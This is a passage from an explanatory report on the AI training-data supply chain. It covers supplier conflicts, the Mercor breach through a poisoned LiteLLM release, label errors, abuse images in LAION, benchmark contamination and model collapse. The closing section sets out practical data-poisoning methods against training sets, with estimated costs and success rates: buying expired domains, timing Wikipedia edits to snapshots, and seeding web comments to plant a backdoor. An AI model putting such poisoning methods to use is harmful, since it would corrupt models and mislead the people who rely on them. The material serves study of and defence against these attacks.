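The chain of intermediaries that kept the client's name from Katya can also keep the workers' identities from the client. A developer may sign with one firm but receive work from people whom a second firm found and a third checked. The developer may not know whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote a legal answer, and the same anonymity could help an attacker join the workforce. 硅星人 reports claims from within the industry that some suppliers sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement.

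Buyers often struggle to spot bad work because they usually turn to outside experts when they lack the expertise themselves. Edwin Chen founded Surge after receiving badly labelled data at Google, Twitter and Facebook from vendors he called "body shops", which gave the work to poorly paid people without relevant backgrounds. More careful checking by qualified people helps but does not catch every fault. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that human reviewers had already screened, after an inspection of 138 problems found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Private training sets get far less scrutiny than this test set, which many outsiders had studied for years.

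### Meta's investment in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at more than $29 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Scale said it would remain independent and keep customers' data from Meta, but several of those customers competed directly with Meta.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Within days of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google planned to leave because Scale's customers worried that a competitor would learn their plans and methods (Buteau, *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*). OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale and said it had already been reducing that work. Reuters reported that Microsoft and xAI were pulling back too. In July, Scale laid off 200 employees, 14% of its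 staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, Wang's successor, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too fast and also cited shifts in demand.

Customers left Scale even though they had no evidence that it had shown Meta anything. A company that prepares training tasks learns which skills its customer is trying to improve, how the customer defines a good answer and often where the current model fails. Customers cannot easily verify a promise of secrecy, and Scale's former chief executive could not forget what he already knew. Buteau concludes that neutrality has become part of what these suppliers sell.

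TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Meta's new laboratory was using Surge and Mercor as well as Scale, in which Meta owned a stake, and that some of the laboratory's researchers considered Scale's data poor, which Meta disputed. Mercor's annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. Customers leaving Scale explain only part of this growth, because demand for expert data was rising anyway. By early 2026 Mercor's clients included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so companies that had worried about a competitor's stake in one supplier were now sharing another supplier with all their main competitors.

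### The Mercor breach

The attack on Mercor began with other companies' software. A group known as TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a tool that scans programs for security flaws, and through it obtained the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI models and has 97 million downloads a month. The group then used the credentials to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM, which searched any computer that installed them for passwords and access keys and sent these to the attackers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates their release to 27 March 2026, but LiteLLM's own account, relayed by TechInformed, gives 24 March. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected.

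On 30 March another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data. Court filings and the hackers' own claims describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. A week later, Mercor had still not confirmed the amount, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Customers were most concerned that the files might reveal how they selected data, what instructions they gave to workers and what they were training their models to do next. Fortune (2026) said reports that the hackers had taken customers' datasets and project details were unconfirmed.

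The sellers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy of the files. That was less than one day's pay for Mercor's contractors, which then totaled more than $1.5 million, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. The files' value depends on how much expert work they contained, which Kannegieter says is unclear. A competitor could use thousands of tasks and grading rules to skip much of the work of designing its own, but it would learn little about training a model from interview recordings alone.

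Mercor finished its investigation in June. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, it told recipients that the incident had affected their personal information. Mercor also said that the breach had affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million registered experts. It added that the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers had Mercor's experts work on the customers' own systems, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The lawsuits allege that more than 40,000 people were exposed, which is consistent with Mercor's account because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. Mercor shared its findings about each customer only with that customer, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone's training methods leaked.

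Meta suspended its work with Mercor in early April and later ended it, citing its security review. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its data but kept its projects running. Anthropic said nothing publicly, and The Next Web reported that Google was assessing the damage. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

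Contractors quickly sued, and HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for northern California that month, claiming negligence, breach of privacy and unfair competition. A *Wall Street Journal* report, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, put the total at seven or more by late April. Plaintiffs soon made claims beyond the breach, alleging that Mercor had monitored their computers, shared background checks with its partners and used recorded interviews to train AI systems without properly telling them. Mercor denies the allegations, calls them speculative and says it obeys the law.

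Mercor kept growing despite this. Its annualised revenue was about $1 billion shortly before the breach and $2 billion in June. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). In July investors were discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double the figure from October 2025. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, which is consistent with yearly revenue of $2 billion if about two-thirds goes to contractors. Losing Meta did not cause a visible drop. The other customers had little to gain by leaving, since the leak could not be undone and they would have had to find the same lawyers and doctors elsewhere.

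### Suppliers depend on their customers too

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, roughly $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models. All other customers brought in $55 million. A few customers could therefore shrink the business drastically by buying less or doing the work themselves. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that labelling firms' customers have cut their spending from time to time.

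Contractors' pay rises and falls with orders, so Mercor can shed most of its costs when a project ends, and contractors like Katya bear much of the loss. The gross margin that covers the company's own staff and software is fairly small, at 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks and other large businesses start paying it to evaluate and train models. It already lists Citi as a customer. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. Some researchers expect such simulations to replace human feedback in certain tasks.

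The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The evidence for this figure is thin, because the source is two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, linked nine firms to such work, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, and cited data indicating that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba.

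Mercor reports that further training on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists improved Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 480 separate test tasks, the model's success rate at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor did not say that Alibaba had bought the training tasks. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major role in improving models from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could pose risks, but did not establish that anyone had sold them.

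The argument became public in early December 2026, when the founders of Scale AI and of Micro1, a competitor, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it had such customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and he denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. With revenue of $2 billion a year, that share is less than $20 million. If that and the $500 million estimate are both right, at least 96% of the Chinese money goes to other American firms. Mercor plans to open an Asian office to attract more customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

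These sales matter to American developers because a supplier can adapt an environment built for one customer and sell it to the next. The first customer may then have helped to train a competitor's model, even though nothing was stolen. Chinese developers risk losing these suppliers, because the US government could forbid the trade, much as its sanctions once made GitHub restrict access in some countries. Their alternatives include the Australian labelling firm Appen and a growing group of Chinese suppliers.

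### Remedies

Using several suppliers protects a developer better against interruption than against leaks. Suppose a developer uses three independent suppliers, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year and a 10% chance of a serious leak. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, although each leak would reveal only part of the developer's work. Real suppliers are less independent than this assumes. They recruit some of the same experts and use the same free software, and the LiteLLM attack reached thousands of companies at once. Google could leave Scale because it had other suppliers, but switching could not guarantee protection from an attack like the one on LiteLLM, which started in a security scanner.

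A company that collects data in-house avoids using an outside firm, but the data is just as sensitive. In spring 2026, Meta had data problems both at a supplier and in its own Model Capability Initiative. That programme, started in April, recorded employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. Meta paused it in June after sensitive data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) and Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026).

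In-house work is also limited by what a company's staff know. Chinese developers have tried hard to do without outside suppliers. In *The data industry is still immature*, tomwong001 writes that they generally find bought data poor and prefer to build their own, with labelling teams at ByteDance and Alibaba to help. According to 硅星人, nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, and researchers elsewhere label examples while they wait for computing time. Yet ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more outside data in 2026, since no developer employs enough surgeons, tax lawyers and traders. Even well-informed outsiders evidently cannot tell who supplies whom, as their accounts of Moonshot conflict. 硅星人 says it rarely buys data, whereas SemiAnalysis credits Surge with much of the improvement in one of Moonshot's models.

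Contracts can limit what a supplier does with a customer's work. Some datasets are exclusive, meaning that the supplier and the developer design them together and only that developer may use them. Others are sold to several buyers, which is cheaper because the buyers share the cost of the experts' time. Exclusivity prevents legal resale but does not protect against theft. Contracts can reduce that risk by requiring experts to work on the customer's own systems, so that the supplier holds fewer files to steal. Mercor gave this as the reason the breach had done little damage to customers' data. The supplier's managers still know what the project is about, so the arrangement would not have reassured Google about Scale.

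Kannegieter argues that the US government should help protect these firms as it already protects defence contractors, with warnings about specific threats, security tests and help after an attack. This would address theft by criminals and foreign states, but it would not stop a competitor from openly buying a supplier.

Audits check either the quality of the data or the security of the firm. To check quality, a buyer can inspect a random sample. If a share *q* of the examples is bad, a sample of *n* misses all of them with probability (1 − q)^n. A sample of 100 misses them all only 0.6% of the time if 5% of the examples are bad, but 37% of the time if 1% are. Sampling therefore catches a careless supplier much more reliably than it catches a few scattered bad examples. Each inspection also needs an expert about as qualified as the person who did the work. Developers also train a model with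 and without a purchased dataset and compare the results. Some have blacklisted suppliers after such tests, 硅星人 reports, but by then they have already paid for the data and the computing.

Security audits have to cover a company's software suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers. An inspector who looked only at Mercor's own code in early March 2026 would have found no trace of the attack, which came through Trivy to LiteLLM and from there to Mercor. Companies often rely on certificates instead of repeating such inspections themselves, but the certificates may be unreliable. ComplianceHub describes a class action connecting Mercor and LiteLLM with Delve, a compliance firm accused of providing fake assurances.

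## Errors, leaked test answers and machine-written text in training data

A developer can drop a supplier whose work is bad, but nobody is responsible for the faults in a web crawl or a free public dataset. Some faults are single bad examples, such as a wrong label or an illegal image. Leaked test answers do little harm to the model but make it look better than it is. Text written by other models is a longer-term worry, because each generation of models could pass its errors on to the next.

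### Wrong labels

Curtis Northcutt and colleagues published the best-known audit of labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, in 2021. They examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets, since developers rely on test sets to choose between models. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a method called confident learning to find suspicious ones. A model first estimates the probability of each category for every example, without having trained on that example. Software then sets a threshold for each category by averaging the model's probabilities for that category across the examples labelled with it. If pictures labelled "tank" get an average of 0.7 for "tank", a picture labelled "truck" that gets 0.8 for "tank" is suspicious. Setting thresholds this way allows for categories about which the model is always unsure.

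Paid workers then reviewed the suspicious examples and confirmed about half as errors. This gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, and about 6% for ImageNet. The true rates are probably higher, since nobody checked the labels that the model hadn't flagged. ImageNet's creators had found only five wrong labels in 1,500 images, or 0.3%. The later audit's rate is higher partly because it also counted pictures that showed objects from several categories. At that rate, roughly 75,000 of ImageNet's training photographs would have doubtful labels, compared with 4,000 at the creators' rate.

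Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on these tests. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones once the labels were corrected, because they had enough capacity to learn the labellers' habitual mistakes along with the categories. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if mislabelled pictures became 6% more common. A company whose data contain more label errors than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model if it tests on uncorrected labels.

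### Illegal and private material

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion online images, with their captions. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 a fellow researcher who had looked at keywords in a public dataset told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that the dataset might contain images of child sexual abuse.

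Thiel's team searched mainly by hashing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). Software reduces each image to a short code, and investigators compare it with the codes of abuse images already known to the authorities and charities, so they don't have to open the files. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The real number is probably higher, because the team checked only part of the dataset and hashing finds only images already catalogued.

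Anti-abuse researchers had thought that image generators produced child abuse imagery by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children, according to another Fortune (2023) report. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* then reported that the models had trained directly on real abuse images.

LAION had said that it used rigorous filters against illegal content, and nobody has explained how the images got through. Thiel had the impression that AI enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the dataset. Ordinary spot checks would not have helped, because the suspected images make up only about one in 1.8 million entries. A random sample of a million entries has a 58% chance of containing none.

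Thiel's team and its partners reported the original links to law enforcement. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and a smaller dataset just before the findings appeared, and in 2024 it published a cleaned version. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that LAION had removed thousands of links. The cleaning does not change earlier copies of the list or models already trained on the images.

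Web crawls also pick up private details, which a model can memorise and repeat. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages of its training text word for word, some with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

### Leaked test answers

A model can memorise exam answers in the same way. Researchers usually publish their tests so that others can use them, and people then discuss the questions on websites that crawlers copy. Suppose a model would honestly solve a share *p* of the problems but has memorised the answers to a share *c*. Its score is then:

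score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that would honestly score 60% gets 68% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers.

Developers who have the training data can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. GPT-3's developers looked for matches of 13 words, but a bug left some of them in the data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. This kind of search also misses translated or reworded questions. Test authors can make leaks easier to detect by adding a canary string, a random sequence of characters that occurs nowhere else, to every file. Developers can then filter out any page that contains the string, and a model that can complete it has evidently trained on the file. Outsiders who cannot see the training data can ask the model to recite the test, or compare its scores on old problems and newly written ones of equal difficulty. Recitation proves that the model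 saw the test, but a model may also have learned something from a problem it fails to recite.

OpenAI used recitation to examine SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that it stopped using in February 2026. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault that programmers reported and repaired in one of 12 public software projects. The model is given the report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI published the collection in 2024. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for retiring the test: faulty tests, which lower scores, and leaked answers, which raise them.

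OpenAI checked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a program that did the same job under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. For example, one description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three that the original programmer had fixed together. Another 5.1% had other defects.

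The overall figure of 59.4% applies to problems chosen for their difficulty, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. Even if all of those are sound, 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, and a model without inside knowledge would be unlikely to score above 83.6%. The best published score was already within three percentage points of that.

However, models could have learned details in training that the problem descriptions left out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the test. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not call for. The model noted in its written reasoning that the setting had probably been added in a later version of the software, something it could have learned only from training.

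OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each problem. GPT-5 had the correct repair and adjusted its approach to the replies. One judging model rated how much the questioned model had revealed, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three questioned models reproduced some repairs or problem descriptions exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced its description and the repair, including line numbers.

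This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much the exposure raised each model's score. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no complete repair. Its problems are also public, so they can leak in time. Writing new problems in private is a more durable solution but costs far more. Some leaks may be intentional. 硅星人 repeats claims that companies in the Chinese AI industry buy test questions to improve their models' rankings.

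### How much of the web machines now write

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, text from language models has spread across the web pages used to train later models. The most thorough measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), ran 5.1 million pages from 71 of Common Crawl's releases between 2019 and 2026 through detectors of machine-written text. It estimates that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, almost twice as fast as in 2023 and 2024. At that pace, it would reach half of all pages in late 2029.

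Detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a detector catches a share *s* of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share *u* of human ones, and it flags a share *f* of all pages, the true share *p* is:

p = (f − u) / (s − u)

If a detector catches 72% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones, and flags a quarter of all pages, the true machine-written share is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on crawls from before 2022, when almost no web text came from models. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the pages entirely in English but 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, apparently because site templates confused it. Without a correction, it would have reported substantial machine-written text before ChatGPT existed.

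Other studies counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) tested 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and counts those that are mostly machine-written.

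| Source | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
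| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Much of the disagreement disappears when old and new pages are counted separately, since a page from 2015 stays human-written however many articles chatbots produce. The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for its errors, but it would have had to miss about seven in ten machine-written pages to turn 33% into 10%, and it missed far fewer in most test collections. The teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page, and one analysed all the text on each page while the other removed menus and similar clutter and dropped very short pages. The share for English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of three, although both teams found it rising. Graphite reports that the share among new articles has been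 flat since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that many articles are now partly human and partly machine work, which makes any count approximate.

Machine-written text is less common on the sites that developers value most. Visokay and colleagues found it on about 6% of pages on American university and government domains, compared with 29.5% on .com domains. They also ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The share was 11.6% in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses and personal sites. A developer who favours well-known sources will therefore train on less machine-written text than the overall figure suggests.

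### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models are trained on the output of earlier ones. The simplest example replaces the language model with a bell curve, which is defined by just its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The first generation fits a curve to *n* real-world measurements. Each later generation draws *n* random numbers from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them, using no new real-world measurements.

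Suppose the current curve has mean μ and variance *V*. The next generation draws samples x₁ to xₙ, computes their mean x̄, and takes the average squared distance from x̄ as its variance. Algebra splits this into two parts:

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first part on the right averages *V*. The second is the squared error of the sample mean, which averages *V*/*n*. The expected new variance is therefore:

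V − V/n = V × (1 − 1/n)

After *t* generations, the expected variance is V × (1 − 1/n)^t, or about V × e^(−t/n), where V is the starting variance and n is the number of samples per generation. With 100 samples, it shrinks by 1% a generation, so 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, remains after 100 generations. A few runs that keep much more of their variance raise this average, and in the median run only about 13% remains.

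Statisticians can remove the downward bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. The variance in each run still shrinks towards zero eventually, because random gains and losses multiply, so a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75%. With 100 samples, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average at 100%. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance in this version goes to zero with certainty if the process continues forever. Each generation also moves the mean by about √(*V*/*n*) in a random direction, and the squares of these movements add up. With 100 samples, the squared distance from the starting point averages 100 × *V*/100 = *V* after 100 generations, equivalent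 to a distance of one original standard deviation.

With a million samples instead of 100, a hundred generations would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01%. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so this effect poses little danger to common words and well-known facts. Rare material is more at risk because even a large dataset contains few samples of it. If each document has a probability *q* of mentioning some obscure fact, the probability that *M* documents all omit it is (1 − q)^M. A fact that should appear once on average has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single generation, and the next model can then produce it only by accident. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse, and use late collapse for output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

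The researchers tested language models by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then read every 64-token block of the articles and generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The next generation of the model was trained on that dataset instead of the articles. Over the generations, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and a value of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

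### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the harsher experiment, each generation of models was trained without any of the data used for earlier generations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding each new batch of machine-written text to the existing data. The researchers trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. An OpenAI model had written the stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The loss on the original kind of story kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

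They explained the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation makes predictions, adds fresh noise and passes them to the next as training data. If *E* is the first model's error, the errors after *n* generations are:

replaced: E × n

accumulated: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

By generation *i*, the newest batch is only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise shifts the model 1/*i* as much as the first batch's did and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first batch's contribution.

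Accumulating data also makes datasets larger, which could have explained the result. The team therefore had each generation discard the old data but produce a larger dataset, *i* times the original size in generation *i*. The error then grows slowly but without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also concludes that growth in proportion to the number of generations is too slow to prevent collapse. Real datasets have grown much faster. If each generation's dataset were 2.4 times the size of the last, matching the yearly growth that Villalobos and colleagues measured, the error would level off at about 1.7 times the first generation's, even if all older data were discarded.

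| Error relative to the first model | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Old data replaced, same size | 10 | 100 |
| Old data replaced, size grows steadily | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Old data replaced, size grows 2.4-fold | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| New data added to old | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Limiting the average error does not prevent every kind of loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a generator of human faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulated data. The generator kept major differences such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses.

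The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer also co-wrote the reply to the collapse theory, so that reply and this critique are not independent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues do accept that the loss of rare material is a real threat.

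The strongest pessimistic result since then is in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which showed in a regression model that larger and larger datasets can stop improving performance if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. This happens because more data averages out random noise but not a consistent error in the synthetic part. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives the same limit for a common training method when real and synthetic data are mixed, but finds that a simple two-stage procedure avoids it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

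Larger experiments found less harm. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on web text rephrased by a model did not necessarily hurt performance and could even improve it. Developers who produce synthetic data on purpose have found the same. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often did harm, even when mixed with plenty of natural text. Unlike rephrased text, which keeps the facts of a human document, these passages can draw only on what the model had already learned.

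Recent theory also emphasizes the source of the text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but a high enough share of real data prevents it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe keeping real human data in the training set as the standard remedy, and add that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many.

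Of the two conditions, accumulation is much closer to real practice. Developers keep their old datasets and have no reason to delete every human-written page before training the next model. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and people still write much of the new text. Models also improved rapidly while the machine-written share of the web rose from almost nothing to about a quarter, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers filter their crawls and much of the improvement came from post-training. Still, the experiments in which models end up producing nonsense are a poor forecast for systems trained on the web.

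Accumulating data protects only what people wrote before machine-written text became common. A model has to learn about newer things, such as a drug approved this year or a weapon that first appeared last month, from recent pages, and a third or more of those may be partly machine-written. If a chatbot makes a mistake about the drug and several websites publish it, the next crawl will contain what look like several independent sources for the same false statement.

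## How attackers get false data into training sets

An attacker can make a false statement look widely confirmed by posting it on several websites. Most web text reaches a model after someone publishes a page, a crawler copies it, software extracts the text, filters discard most of it, and a developer trains on the rest. An outsider can write or change pages but can't control the later steps. Contractors and people who share datasets or models online can add material during post-training, where the datasets are smaller, so each false example makes up a larger share.

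### Web addresses that change hands

LAION's image datasets contain only links and captions, so each developer who uses one has to download the pictures. They may do this years after LAION compiled the dataset, and the picture at a link may have changed by then. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could exploit this and called the method split-view poisoning.

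Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The new owner can put any picture at the listed addresses, though the captions in the dataset stay the same. In LAION-400M, an earlier list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on lapsed domains. An attacker who bought the cheapest domains first could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. The same sum would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some domains lapsed in that time, so on the day it was released an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

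The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To see whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests for missing images, returning only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, models trained on it misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. Six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints of the original images, which let downloaders detect a swap.

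### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on snapshots, complete copies of the encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes twice a month. If an article contains a false sentence when the snapshot software copies it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer deletes it from the article five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this. The software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

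An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot copies it, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to reverse the edit. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues cautiously estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, counting an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest time the software could have copied the article and survived past the latest. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable, with a maximum of 25.3%, mainly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

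Editing Wikipedia is free, so the paper gives no price for this attack. Wikipedia would block accounts that made thousands of false edits, so nobody could realistically poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. But an attacker with a narrow aim, such as changing what models learn about one company, would need to edit only a few articles and could try again at the next snapshot.

### Comments on other people's websites

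Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied a route that covers far more of the web: the comment sections under articles and blog posts. Their attacker posts on many pages without knowing which ones a developer will use. The chance that one attempt reaches the training set is:

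P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

To estimate the first factor, they examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of December 2025 and found comment systems on 3.4%. They posted nothing on real websites. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced the existing comments with invented questions and answers of about 38 words each, then ran the pages through software that Dolma 3's developers had used. The extraction step, which strips out menus and page code, kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters. The result is:

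0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the training set has to try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is this probability. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Getting that many into the training set would take roughly 190,000 pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
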